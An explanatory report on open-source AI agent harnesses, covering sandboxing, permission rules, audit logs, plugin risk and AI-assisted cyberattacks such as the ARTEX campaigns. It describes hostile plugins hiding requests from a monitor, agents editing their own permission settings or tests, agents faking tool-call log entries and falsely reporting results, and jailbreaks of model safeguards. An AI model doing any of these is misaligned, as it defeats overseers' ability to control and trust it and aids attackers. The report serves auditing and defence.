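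Liu and colleagues tested the whole ClawKeeper system on 140 attack cases, with GLM-5 as the model and two people judging the outcomes. ClawKeeper stopped 123 (88%), while existing security tools stopped between 45% and 70% in the categories they covered. Each of the seven categories had only 20 cases, so the difference between ClawKeeper's best category (90%) and its worst (85%) is one case. The main results don't show how much the Watcher adds, because they cover all three parts together, or how often ClawKeeper interrupts harmless work, because all the cases were attacks.

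The Watcher is harder to remove than a plugin, but it still depends on one. A hostile plugin in the working agent might leave some requests out of the stream or ignore the signal to pause. If the hostile plugin opens a file directly, there may be no tool request to report. The Watcher could raise an alarm when the stream is missing, but a false stream would be harder to notice.

If the Watcher shares a computer and a user account with the working agent, hostile code could shut it down. Running it on a remote server prevents this, but the user must then send private session data to that server. Liu and colleagues offer both options and recommend running it locally for confidential work. A separate account on the same computer would be a reasonable compromise.

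An outside supervisor would be much stronger if actions had to pass through it. For example, the shop could give the email password only to the supervisor, so the agent would have to ask the supervisor to send each message. A plugin could still give a false reason for an email, but it could not send one from the shop's account without the supervisor's approval.

### Defaults, and who may loosen them

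Many users probably keep a harness's default limits. Omarchy, a Linux distribution that offers DeepSeek Harness as one of its default agents, starts it with full access. According to Starry Hope, the agent in this mode runs commands and opens windows without asking first. During one test, it switched between workspaces on its own, and a system menu ended up open.

OpenAI advises people to use Codex's full-access profile only when they intend to give such broad access. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* recommends running the harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container with limited privileges, getting human approval for any action that could cause significant changes, and installing only reviewed plugins from trusted sources. Full access on someone's everyday desktop goes against at least DeepSeek's advice on approval. The best argument for it is that frequent prompts slow the work and people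 may start to approve them without reading. Full access is much easier to defend in a disposable virtual machine with no private data.

Even a good default does little if a project can override it. Cdoing Agent's *Permissions & Sandbox* gives project settings, including those a team shares through its code repository, priority over the user's own. This helps teams keep the same rules on every computer, but someone who downloads a stranger's project may also get the stranger's permission settings.

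The agent might also edit those settings. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in one of Docker's sandboxes can change any file in the project folder, including configuration files and the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. By default, the changes appear on the user's computer immediately. If the harness reads its permissions from that folder, the agent could loosen its own limits for the next session without escaping the sandbox.

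A safer rule is that project settings may tighten a user's limits but never loosen them. If U is the set of actions the user allows and P is the set the project allows, the agent may do only

U ∩ P,

which can never contain more than U. Suppose the user allows editing and testing, and the project allows testing and publishing. Under this rule, the agent may only test. If the project settings replaced the user's, it could also publish. Selfonomy's *Tool & Shell Permissions*, the manual of a small agent project, applies a similar rule to its fixed boundaries on files and the network. Permission settings can block an action or require approval, but they cannot widen those boundaries.

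When a project has a good reason to need more access than the rule allows, the harness can ask the user for a specific exception. The code editor Zed can request access to a single website or folder, and the user can grant it for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or always. Zed saves permanent exceptions in a settings file. The agent must also be unable to edit that file, or it could write its own exceptions.

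Rules can also stop applying when a user switches harnesses. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, which describes software for running several harnesses in sandboxes, says that if a harness does not support a rule, it skips the rule with a warning and the run continues. With Codex and Grok Build, a list of forbidden commands has no effect if everything else is allowed by default, so the outer sandbox has to provide the protection.

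### One folder and one web address

Suppose the online shop wants a plugin that updates its prices in foreign currencies. The plugin needs to read and write one folder, `prices`, and fetch exchange rates from one website. If the programmer installs it as an ordinary DeepSeek Harness plugin, it can reach everything that the harness can. A safer way is to package it as an MCP server and run it in a container, so that the harness can call it but its code runs elsewhere. The programmer can then put each permission out of the plugin's reach:

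| Permission | Where the limit sits | Why the plugin cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write `prices` | The container's settings, which attach only that folder | The settings file is outside the container |
| Fetch exchange rates | A proxy on the host, which is the container's only connection to the internet | The proxy and its list of allowed sites are outside the container |
| Publish the new prices | The shop's website, where a person has to log in and approve them | The plugin has no account there |
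| Keep a record of connections | The proxy's log | The container cannot write to the log |

Existing products can do much of this. TanStack describes a setting that makes a proxy on the host enforce network rules for Docker's sandboxes. The proxy can allow or refuse a website but cannot pause a request for a person to approve, so approval has to happen elsewhere, which in the shop is the website's login page. The programmer should also keep the shop's passwords and access keys out of the container. Tensorlake's bundle, for example, never copies the user's DeepSeek key into the sandbox.

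The agent must not be able to change these limits either. If it has a shell under the programmer's account, it may be able to edit the container's settings or start a new container with more access. The programmer should therefore store the settings under an administrator account and run the harness under an account that can't manage containers.

The programmer also has to choose the folder carefully. If the programmer attached the whole project instead of `prices`, the plugin could add a script that Git would later run under the programmer's account. `prices` should contain only data, and the shop's website should check that each price is a number within a sensible range.

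A hostile plugin could still damage the price files, so the shop needs a backup. The plugin could also send the files' contents to the exchange-rate website inside its requests. The programmer could prevent this by having a separate program on the host download the rates into the folder every hour, so that the plugin needs no internet access.

The plugin's reply to the harness is harder to control because the model reads it. A plugin that should reply "prices updated" could instead reply with an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The container can't prevent this, so the main agent needs its own limits, such as an account without access to the list.

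Setting up a container for every plugin takes work, and some plugins, such as one that replaces the agent loop, need to run inside the harness. It is simpler to put the whole harness in one virtual machine, as DeepSeek recommends. This protects everything outside the machine, but all the plugins inside share the same access. If one plugin needs the price files and another needs the customer list, each could read both.

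## Does open source code make these agents easier to audit?

Open source code makes it easier to find out how a harness is meant to work. An auditor usually also needs to know which code a particular user is running and what the agent did. DeepSeek Harness helps with both, mainly by providing a command that prints the configuration and by logging each session, but a hostile plugin can get around these features.

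### Reading the published code

An auditor with the source code can read the default agent loop or search every file for a feature. noze searched DeepSeek's repository for five names associated with running models locally, such as Ollama and vLLM, and found none of them. The August preview therefore seemed to have no built-in way to run a model on the user's own hardware, although users could connect it to a separate program that could. noze also found a launcher based on Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and the network. With a closed harness, outsiders would have to infer such details from its behaviour or trust the vendor.

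Code is harder to follow when many plugins interact. *CordisBench* (2026) tested whether language models can predict what happens as Cordis plugins stop and restart. With two to four interactions, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right every time and GPT-5.6 Luna 91% of the time. With 8 to 32 interactions, Gemini's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT's to 40%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 22% to 4%. Stronger models would probably do better, but an auditor who uses a model to review plugins should still check its predictions by running the code.

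### Does the package match the source?

Most users run JavaScript that DeepSeek converts from its TypeScript source and publishes on npm, rather than the files in the repository. On 16 August, npm offered version 0.1.0-rc.6, but noze found that the repository's public history stopped at rc.5, so no commit (a saved state of the code) matched the newer package. The repository also had no tags or releases, which normally connect a version number to a commit.

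Someone who had read all the public source would therefore not have read the source of the package users could download. DeepSeek may have published the package before updating the repository, and the difference may have been trivial. An auditor could unpack the package and read the JavaScript, but converted code is often harder to read and has no history of who changed what.

Later releases at least fixed the labelling. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) tested a named release, dsh-v0.2.0-rc.1, and ifeng reported that version 0.2.2-alpha.3 appeared on GitHub as a pre-release on 3 November. Nobody seems to have published a check that the npm packages now match their commits.

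The same commit can behave differently depending on whether it is run directly from source or built first. According to a September guide by the Russian site Electrikman (2026), users reported that tool calls failed in version 0.1.6-alpha.2 when they launched it directly from source. In one detailed report, the built version of the same commit worked.

npm supports a more reliable link between package and source, called provenance. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that a trusted build service creates the package and produces a signed statement of which commit and build instructions it used. A signature made with the developer's own key can't establish that link. It is unclear whether DeepSeek publishes its packages this way.

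Provenance doesn't show that the code is safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* leaves it to developers to audit the linked source and decide whether to trust it. Socket, a software security company, reported that ten malicious versions of another npm package, OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all had valid provenance.

### What is installed on the user's computer?

DeepSeek's packages are only part of an installation, because users add plugins and change settings. DeepSeek's readme, reproduced in Socket's *@deepseek-ai/dsh*, describes the command that prints the combined configuration and another that prints the defaults. Comparing the two outputs should show what the user has changed.

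The printed configuration can go out of date during a session. If a profile's `patchReload` setting is `live`, the harness watches its patch files for changes, and if it is `startup`, the harness applies them once. An auditor who wants one configuration for the whole session can choose `startup`, but would still need to watch for plugins that the agent adds in creator mode.

The installed version of a harness can also change. Socket's *dsh-self-upgrade* describes a community plugin that, when the user confirms, installs the latest version of the harness from npm and restarts it. Old versions can also disappear from npm. Socket's *dsh-git* shows that version 0.3.1 of a Git plugin is no longer there. An auditor should therefore keep copies of the files as well as a list of version numbers.

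### What the session log records

DeepSeek states that its session log contains everything the model sees, including instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results, the scheduling of subagents, and any text the harness adds to the context. The log is append-only, so the harness adds new events at the end and does not change earlier ones. For the online shop's basket repair, the log would contain the programmer's request, the failed test, the edit and the successful test. A "Trajectory" view lets the user inspect events by source.

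Resuming, forking and replaying a session all use the same events. To resume a session, the harness rebuilds the record from the log and continues. A fork starts a separate session from an earlier point, so the programmer could go back to just before the edit and try another fix. A replay goes through the recorded events again.

Forks can confuse an auditor, because the first basket test appears in both sessions' histories even though it ran only once. A library for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, deals with this by recording which session and event each fork came from. It also lets developers retrieve both the full transcript and the shortened history that the model sees after compaction. An auditor needs both to check whether compaction removed a user's warning before the agent ignored it.

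### What the log can miss

A plugin can act without its action appearing in the log. The order-lookup plugin described earlier emails the staff when it loads. The plugin's own code sends the email without a request from the model, so a log of what the model sees may not include it. In that case, the auditor would have to check the mail server's records.

The log may also be on the user's own computer, where any program running under the user's account can ordinarily edit it. "Append-only" describes how the harness writes the file, and doesn't stop other programs from changing it. One way to reveal changes is to give each event a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the event and on the previous hash:

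hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is event i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing event 5 changes h₅ and every later hash. If another computer regularly stores the latest hash, an attacker who rewrites older events will produce a log that no longer matches the stored hash. This check can't detect an event that was already false when the harness wrote it.

Agents have already produced false entries. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026. The agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained fakes, all small in scale. The investigators also saw attempts to alter earlier entries but did not establish that any succeeded.

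Remote models are also hard to audit. The log can contain the model's name, but the provider may change the model behind that name, and the user can't hash weights on someone else's server.

A log also doesn't establish that the work was good. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a standard log with required fields for the harness's name and version, and an optional field for what the session produced, such as a commit. It notes that the log covers what happened in the session, not the outcome. For the shop, the auditor would still have to run the basket test on the final code.

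### Replaying a log and rerunning the agent

A replay reads stored replies and results, so the sequence stays the same each time. It need not call the model or send an email again. A rerun gives the agent the same task but asks the model for new replies, and one different reply can change everything after it. If each of 40 steps has a 98% chance of matching the original, the chance that all of them match is only

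0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

*HarnessMinusMinus* includes two separate sets of 288 runs with an unchanged DeepSeek Harness. The agent succeeded 25 times in one set and 22 times in the other.

An auditor can use a replay to help establish what happened in one run, and reruns to help estimate how often it would happen. The auditor should not dismiss a log just because a rerun went differently. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaking a file in each run, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 reruns will show the leak (0.99²⁰).

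An auditor can also apply a new permission rule to the tool calls in an old log to see which ones it would have blocked. The result is reliable only up to the first blocked call, because the model would then have received a refusal and might have made different calls.

### Auditing actions with independent records

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, tested what an auditor can find with records that the agent can't edit. Their benchmark, HarnessAudit-Bench, has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The users' requests are harmless, but each task limits which tools and records the agents may use, and includes plausible records that they aren't allowed to use. Most of the tests involve teams of agents with different roles, and also limit what the agents may tell each other.

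Simulated services record every tool call, data access and message between agents. The scoring rules stay hidden until the run ends. For 105 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote five disrupted versions each, with planted instructions, unclear goals or software errors.

The overall score is

S × (0.7C + 0.15A + 0.15R),

where S measures how well the agents stayed within their limits, C is task completion, A is the validity of the steps along the way, and R is stability under disruption. Because S multiplies everything else, agents can't make up for broken limits by finishing more work. GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, for instance, scored 0.53 × (0.7 × 0.66 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.40) ≈ 0.32.

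Some of the ten configurations show how far completion and safety can diverge:

| Model and harness | Task completion | Stayed within limits, average | Stayed within limits on data access | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
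| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best overall score, but its results table lists 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed the most work and would look best to someone who checked only the results. Of the three types of limit, all ten configurations did worst on data access. Agents typically chose a reasonable tool but used it on the wrong record, and a log that listed only tool names would not show that error.

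Working in teams made violations more common. Single agents scored 0.91 for staying within limits on tools, while teams scored 0.64. For limits on data access, single agents scored 0.85 and teams 0.63.

The same method worked on Claude Code, whose source is not open, so independent records may matter more than access to the source for finding out what an agent did. These records are harder to get outside a benchmark, because someone has to specify in advance which ones each task needs. GPT-5.4 graded the less clear-cut parts of the test and was also one of the models tested, but fixed checks decided whether an agent had broken a limit.

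Few harnesses come with strong audit records. Hu concludes that "high-assurance audit is rare" among the 70 surveyed projects, only three or four of which had logs designed to reveal tampering.

### A portable specification

Gertler and colleagues propose a common format for describing any harness, based on the eight parts listed at the start. Their format has five records:

- what the developer ships in a release
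- which parts may change afterwards, and with whose permission
- the configuration at the start of a run
- every important change during the run
- the configuration and outcome at the end

A change is important if it affects one of the eight parts, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The record should include the old and new values, who or what asked for the change, who authorised it, and how long it lasted.

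This would help auditors notice when small changes add up. In one of the paper's examples, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool.

The proposal has the same weakness as the session log, because an agent that can switch off an approval step may also be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing the record of changes where the agent can't write to it and comparing it with separate observations of the running system. They also want developers to state which parts nobody can observe.

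Companies may object that a full description reveals trade secrets. A public version could replace private instructions with hashes, and authorised auditors could see the originals. So far this is only a proposal. Claude Code does not generate on its own the records of the run's start and end that appear in the paper's worked example. The eight parts come mostly from studies of coding agents, so they may suit other agents less well.

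### Disclosing the harness in evaluations

A published test result, whether for safety or capability, is hard to check if the reader doesn't know which harness produced it. According to preliminary OpenAI tests cited by Gertler and colleagues, models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold with a production harness and instructions instead of OpenAI's research setup.

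*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* asks evaluators to publish a "Harness Card" covering execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checks and permissions. For model comparisons, it recommends either using one stated harness for all models or testing each model in several. The second design needs at least two models and two harnesses.

The paper's own experiment tested three models in three harnesses, running each model on 100 coding tasks twice in every harness. Changing the harness reversed the order of a pair of models in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depended on a lead of half a percentage point, or one run out of 200. The experiment therefore supports disclosing the harness more strongly than it supports any particular ranking of the models.

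Some evaluators already provide much of this information. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which tests agents on making 3D games, gives the version of DeepSeek Harness (0.1.1-rc.2), the profile, and the tools available to the main agent. Liu and Han tested version 0.1.2-rc.1, and *HarnessMinusMinus* used 0.2.0-rc.1. Without those version numbers, readers might assume that all three tested the same program.

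### A manifest for one deployment

A manifest is a list of everything that makes up a deployment. This example is for the online shop, with invented details and shortened hashes:

```yaml
deployment: shop-coding-agent
recorded_at: 2026-11-20T09:00Z
model:
  provider: DeepSeek
  name: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash
  reasoning_effort: high
  weights_hash: unavailable   # remote model
harness:
  version: 0.2.2-rc.1
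  package_hash: 41c0...
  source_commit: unconfirmed
  profile: web
  combined_config_hash: 9e7a...
  patch_reload: startup
loop:
  package: default-agent-loop
  hash: b13d...
context_builder:
  package: default-compaction
  hash: 77f2...
plugins:                      # list every active plugin
  - name: order-lookup
    version: 1.4.0
    hash: c58e...
    can_reach: [order database, staff email]
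instructions:
  - file: AGENTS.md
    hash: 02ab...
skills: []
permissions:
  automatic: [read code, run tests]
  ask_first: [edit code, send email]
  forbidden: [publish website]
sandbox:
  type: virtual machine
  folders: [shop-code]
  network: [model provider, order database, mail server]
log:
  copy_sent_to: separate server
  agent_can_edit_copy: false
  keep_for_days: 180
changes_allowed_without_review: [session notes]
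```

The entries "unavailable" and "unconfirmed" are useful because they show the auditor what the operator could not check. A program outside the harness should generate as much of the manifest as possible, because a list that someone updates by hand will soon be wrong. The program should also save copies of the hashed files.

A manifest can also control the agent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a research system that runs on a modified copy of DeepSeek Harness. Each session has its own manifest, which contains the instructions and lists the only tools that can run. Before every step, the harness queries a separate program to check whether the session may continue.

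Nobody can test every possible configuration, so the operator has to decide which changes require a new test. A reasonable set of rules would be:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Different model, model version or reasoning setting | Repeat the full safety test |
| New agent loop or context builder | Repeat the full safety test |
| Looser permissions or sandbox, or a new way to send data out | Repeat the full safety test, including planted instructions |
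| New harness version | Compare the files, then repeat the full test unless the differences clearly can't affect the agent |
| New or updated plugin | Review the code and test the tasks that use it; repeat the full test if it can alter prompts, tool calls or permissions |
| Edited instructions or skills | Run a shorter fixed set of safety tests |
| Stricter permissions | Check that ordinary work still succeeds |
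| New log settings | Perform a few known actions and check that they appear in the log |

Even a plugin that only changes colours needs a code review if it runs inside the harness. The operator should also repeat the short test regularly, perhaps weekly, in case the provider changes the remote model without announcing it.

### Many eyes, but not much time

Open code has already let outsiders do useful work on DeepSeek Harness. *Beyond the Black Box* removed the harness's telemetry and its automatic uploads of session logs and plugin lists, and added a step that removes identifying details immediately before a request goes to the model. Electrikman mentions public reports from users about weaknesses in code mode and the sandbox.

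Outsiders can repeat evaluations too. On Liu and Han's 45 hard coding tasks, DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21, the same number as Claude Code in its first run with that model. Researchers can test a harness without its source, as they did here with Claude Code, but an open licence also lets them keep and share old versions.

The code is growing faster than people can review it. TechNode reported version 0.1.5 on 10 September. Version 0.1.6-alpha.2 followed on 17 September, IT Home reported 0.1.7-rc.2 on 25 September, and version 0.2 came out on 29 September. An auditor who needed three weeks to review 0.1.5 would have finished after 0.2 replaced it.

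Small additions can change what a reviewer has to check. The November pre-release added a tool that can create, edit, delete and move several files in one call, according to ifeng. The tool is off by default, but if someone turned it on, a permission rule that covers only the older editing tool could miss its changes.

Plugins are a bigger problem. Amplifying, citing DeepSeek's count, lists roughly 35,000 third-party plugins. Reviewing each for one hour would take about 19 person-years, at 1,800 working hours a year, and many would have new versions by then. An operator can reduce the work by choosing one release and a few plugins and reviewing only those, but still has to review later security fixes and decide which to install.

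## What does free distribution change about misuse and responsibility?

The publisher of a freely distributed harness can stop releasing new versions but cannot take back copies people already have. The company that runs the model can often still refuse an attacker's requests or close their account, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. European law imposes few duties on developers of free harnesses and more on model providers and companies that build products from the code.

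### What a publisher can no longer do

ARTEX is an open-source harness for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026. Goh, in *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*, reports that cyberattacks had targeted at least nine South Korean banks since late September, and that the security company CrowdStrike linked the likely attacker to ARTEX. The developer then announced that ARTEX would become closed source. In doing so, the developer opposed any illegal use of it and denied responsibility for such use.

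The repository disappeared on 8 October, but Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026) reports that people can still get ARTEX from independent forks, archives and translated versions. A month later, the security company Check Point found 1,608 live copies that anyone could reach over the internet, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a paid version. Microsoft, which has tracked the attacks, does not link ThreatBook to them.

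A publisher also can't force anyone to update. When DeepSeek fixed the flaw that could lift a session's limits, the fix protected only people who installed the new version. Autumn-27 has stopped maintaining ARTEX, so a security team that still uses it for legitimate work now depends on whoever maintains a fork.

The publisher of DeepSeek Harness cannot refuse a user, because the MIT licence gives the same permission to everyone who obtains a copy. The only condition is that they keep the copyright notice and the licence text, and the licence has no clause for withdrawing the permission. By contrast, a company that sells access to a closed harness can ask customers who they are and close their accounts.

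A plugin-first design makes built-in restrictions even easier to remove. If DeepSeek added a plugin that blocks requests to attack other people's computers, a user could disable it with a short entry in a patch file.

The publisher still controls its name, its official downloads and any services it runs. For example, DeepSeek could refuse to list an attack plugin in its planned marketplace, but the plugin's author could publish it elsewhere.

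### Who can still see or stop misuse?

The answer depends on the model as well as the harness:

| Pairing | What the harness's maker can do | What the model's maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open harness, hosted model | See what the harness reports back, unless the user removes the reporting | If it hosts the model, see the text of each call, refuse it, or suspend the account |
| Open harness, open-weight model on the user's hardware | The same | Nothing |
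| Closed harness, hosted model | Require a login, force an update or close the account, if the harness depends on its servers | If it hosts the model, see the text of each call, refuse it, or suspend the account |
| Closed harness, open-weight model on the user's hardware | The same as for any closed harness | Nothing |

Model providers can still act against misuse when the harness is open, as a case investigated by Unit 42 shows. A Chinese-speaking attacker mainly used Hermes Agent with DeepSeek's hosted model. There were also signs that the attacker used Codex, whose command-line program is open source, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's safety systems had also disabled an account that the company believes was linked to the campaign.

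The attacker had loosened the permission settings in four harnesses, including Claude Code, which is closed-source. Unit 42 notes that those settings don't affect safeguards that run on a provider's servers.

However, providers' control is limited when their safeguards are weak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but that attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded 98–100% of the time, even through DeepSeek's own hosted service.

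An attacker can also change providers. Check Point examined the databases of ten ARTEX installations that their operators had left exposed, and saw a model's safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. If an attacker tries a request on k models, and model i refuses with probability rᵢ, the chance that at least one complies is

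1 − r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ,

assuming that the refusals are independent. With three models that each refuse 90% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. Real models probably tend to refuse the same requests, which would make it lower. But if one model never refuses, the chance is 100% however strict the others are. A harness that works with any model thus lets an attacker look for the weakest safeguards.

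Suspending an account may not stop the person behind it either. The attacker Unit 42 described reached the American models through a third-party service that made the requests harder to trace. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that Amazon observed in October and November, in which thieves used stolen access keys to run models and used the models to look for more keys. Closing the accounts linked to those keys would first affect the people they were stolen from.

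Many people pay a hosting company to run open-weight models, and that company can still refuse requests or close accounts, as the model's maker would. But when an attacker runs both the harness and the model on their own hardware, only outsiders such as the victim, the internet provider and the police can step in. Struppek and colleagues also point out that nobody can patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

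One company may control both a closed harness and the hosted model it uses, but it still has to notice the misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group's attack on about 30 organisations. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group convinced Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation.

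A closed harness can also run an open-weight model. Liu and Han, for example, tested Claude Code with DeepSeek's models. The maker can still block a user if the harness has to contact the maker's servers, but if it works offline, the maker has little more control than an open-source author. For years, criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a closed commercial program for simulating attacks.

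### DeepSeek's use policy and the MIT licence

DeepSeek's Safe Use Policy prohibits using the harness "or its derivatives" for military purposes, cyberattacks, or chemical or biological attacks. It also prohibits harmful manipulation, harassment, spreading information verified as false, and any illegal use. The MIT licence permits use for any purpose.

The policy doesn't mention the licence or say which one applies if they conflict. It also describes no penalty. Anyone who discovers a violation is asked to report it to the same email address DeepSeek gives for security flaws.

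DeepSeek could argue that someone who read the policy and then downloaded the harness accepted the policy as a separate contract. But the MIT licence doesn't require acceptance of any other terms, and someone who gets a copy from npm or a colleague may never see the policy. No court seems to have ruled on an MIT licence combined with a separate policy like this. Most likely, a defence contractor that uses the harness does not infringe DeepSeek's copyright, but might break a contract if it had clearly agreed to the policy.

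DeepSeek has handled this differently for at least one of its models. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the model's licence lists prohibited uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model or a modified version to include those prohibitions as enforceable terms in their own licence.

Adding the same prohibitions to the harness's licence would disqualify the harness as open source under the Open Source Definition, the most widely used standard for open-source licences, which does not allow restrictions on fields of use. The prohibitions would probably deter some companies but few criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws.

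DeepSeek has much more power over people who use its hosted models than over people who download them, because hosted users need an account and have to accept the terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek legal considerations for enterprise users* (2025) explains that people who run a downloaded DeepSeek model do not have to share data with the company or agree to its platform terms.

### What misuse has been documented?

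On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the NCSC said that attackers were misusing agent software built for penetration testing, and had broken into some systems and made some services unavailable. They combined the software with cheap, efficient open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, although the tools were common and the weaknesses they exploited were not new.

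ARTEX is one of at least six such harnesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count by the security company Infrawatch of 8,105 computers running them. Some of these belong to honest testers. The security company Censys separately counted 1,465 computers with exposed ARTEX consoles and found other tools that attackers often use on only 155 of them, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). Attackers may still run some of the other 1,310, but the finding suggests that the number of installations is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

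Individual campaigns provide better evidence:

| Campaign | Harness | Main model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | ARTEX, with some use of Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal data |
| Spying by the group Vapor Panda | ARTEX | A DeepSeek model | More than 200 organisations targeted, with further activity confirmed inside nine |
| Theft of certificates for signing iPhone apps | ARTEX | Probably a DeepSeek model | More than 300 certificates, three of them fully validated |
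| Cryptocurrency theft | ARTEX | Not reported | 230 findings, but no money |
| Unit 42's case | Hermes Agent | DeepSeek's hosted model | No successful attack by the agent acting alone |
| Anthropic's case of November 2025 | Anthropic's own product | Claude | About 30 organisations targeted |

The figure for the banks comes from an FBI notice of 13 November, which Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises. The FBI also describes an ARTEX attack through a cloud backup service that gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 of the service's customer accounts.

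Reports differ on the scale of the Vapor Panda campaign. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* says CrowdStrike confirmed activity at nine organisations after the initial break-in, while The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The larger figure may include systems that the attackers entered without going further.

Unit 42's numbers are also unclear. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42 reports data theft from three organisations and control of 11 other systems, but says it could confirm only three successes in total. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some by hand and some through the agent, and only the attempts by hand succeeded. The agent's attempts failed because of how the target systems were set up. The agent also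 accidentally put the attacker's files online, which is how Unit 42 found them.

Agents in these campaigns could work for a long time without help. In the cryptocurrency case, they exchanged 400,791 messages on 292 objectives, nearly 1,400 each, and the operator sent no instructions after setting the goals. Some of the agents reported thefts that had not happened. In the Vapor Panda campaign, a person kept directing the agents. Google researcher Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that there was still no evidence of hacking with no human involved.

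None of these cases clearly involved a model running on the attacker's own hardware. Open-weight models matter partly because they are cheap and many companies host them, so a hosting company could have refused at least some of this work. But the cases are not a random sample. Researchers found several of them because attackers left servers exposed, and an attacker careful enough to run everything privately is less likely to make that mistake.

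### How much does the harness add?

Harnesses seem to add speed and scale to attacks, but it is hard to say how much. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model on the same attack tasks with and without ARTEX.

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, according to Help Net Security. The harness uses existing testing tools, and adds a shared record of findings and a planner that divides the work among several agents. One group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In another case, an agent took data from a cloud service five minutes after it began searching for a way in.

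The attack that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 also suggests that organising the work matters more than new techniques. Anthropic gave the attack the maximum risk score of 100, even though it used about as many techniques as attackers with medium scores. It stood out for how the attackers used an agent to run the operation. They did this with a closed product, so the benefit comes from having a harness, whether or not its code is open.

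Harnesses may help unskilled attackers most. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* reports CrowdStrike's assessment that the attacker was effective despite fairly limited technical skills. The attacker used both ARTEX and Claude Code, so the case doesn't show how much either one contributed.

The model's price matters too. The agents that stole signing certificates processed about 36 billion tokens over roughly two weeks, which Check Point estimates cost between $700 and $1,500. That is $233 to $500 for each of the three validated certificates. The FBI says attackers favour DeepSeek's Flash models because the models are capable and relatively cheap, and because they show no obvious safeguards when someone describes an attack as a penetration test.

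Speed also makes attacks easier to detect. By default, ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity, and its rapid bursts of requests stand out in a victim's logs. The NCSC warns that developers could make future harnesses stealthy.

ARTEX was built to attack systems, while DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw are for general work and did not feature in these campaigns. But a general harness can be adapted quickly. The attacker Unit 42 described gave Hermes Agent two custom skills and used an open-source MCP server to find targets. A third skill, which comes with Hermes Agent, is designed to get models to ignore their safeguards. Nous Research bears more responsibility for including that skill than for giving the agent a shell, which almost every coding agent has.

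### The case for open release

Security teams need many of the same abilities as attackers, and they can use a harness like ARTEX to test their own systems before attackers do. Closing the project took updates away from those teams, while attackers kept their copies. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC likewise said that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence.

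Defenders may also need a model that will read malicious code without refusing. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can choose one that does this, and can keep the details of an attack from outside companies.

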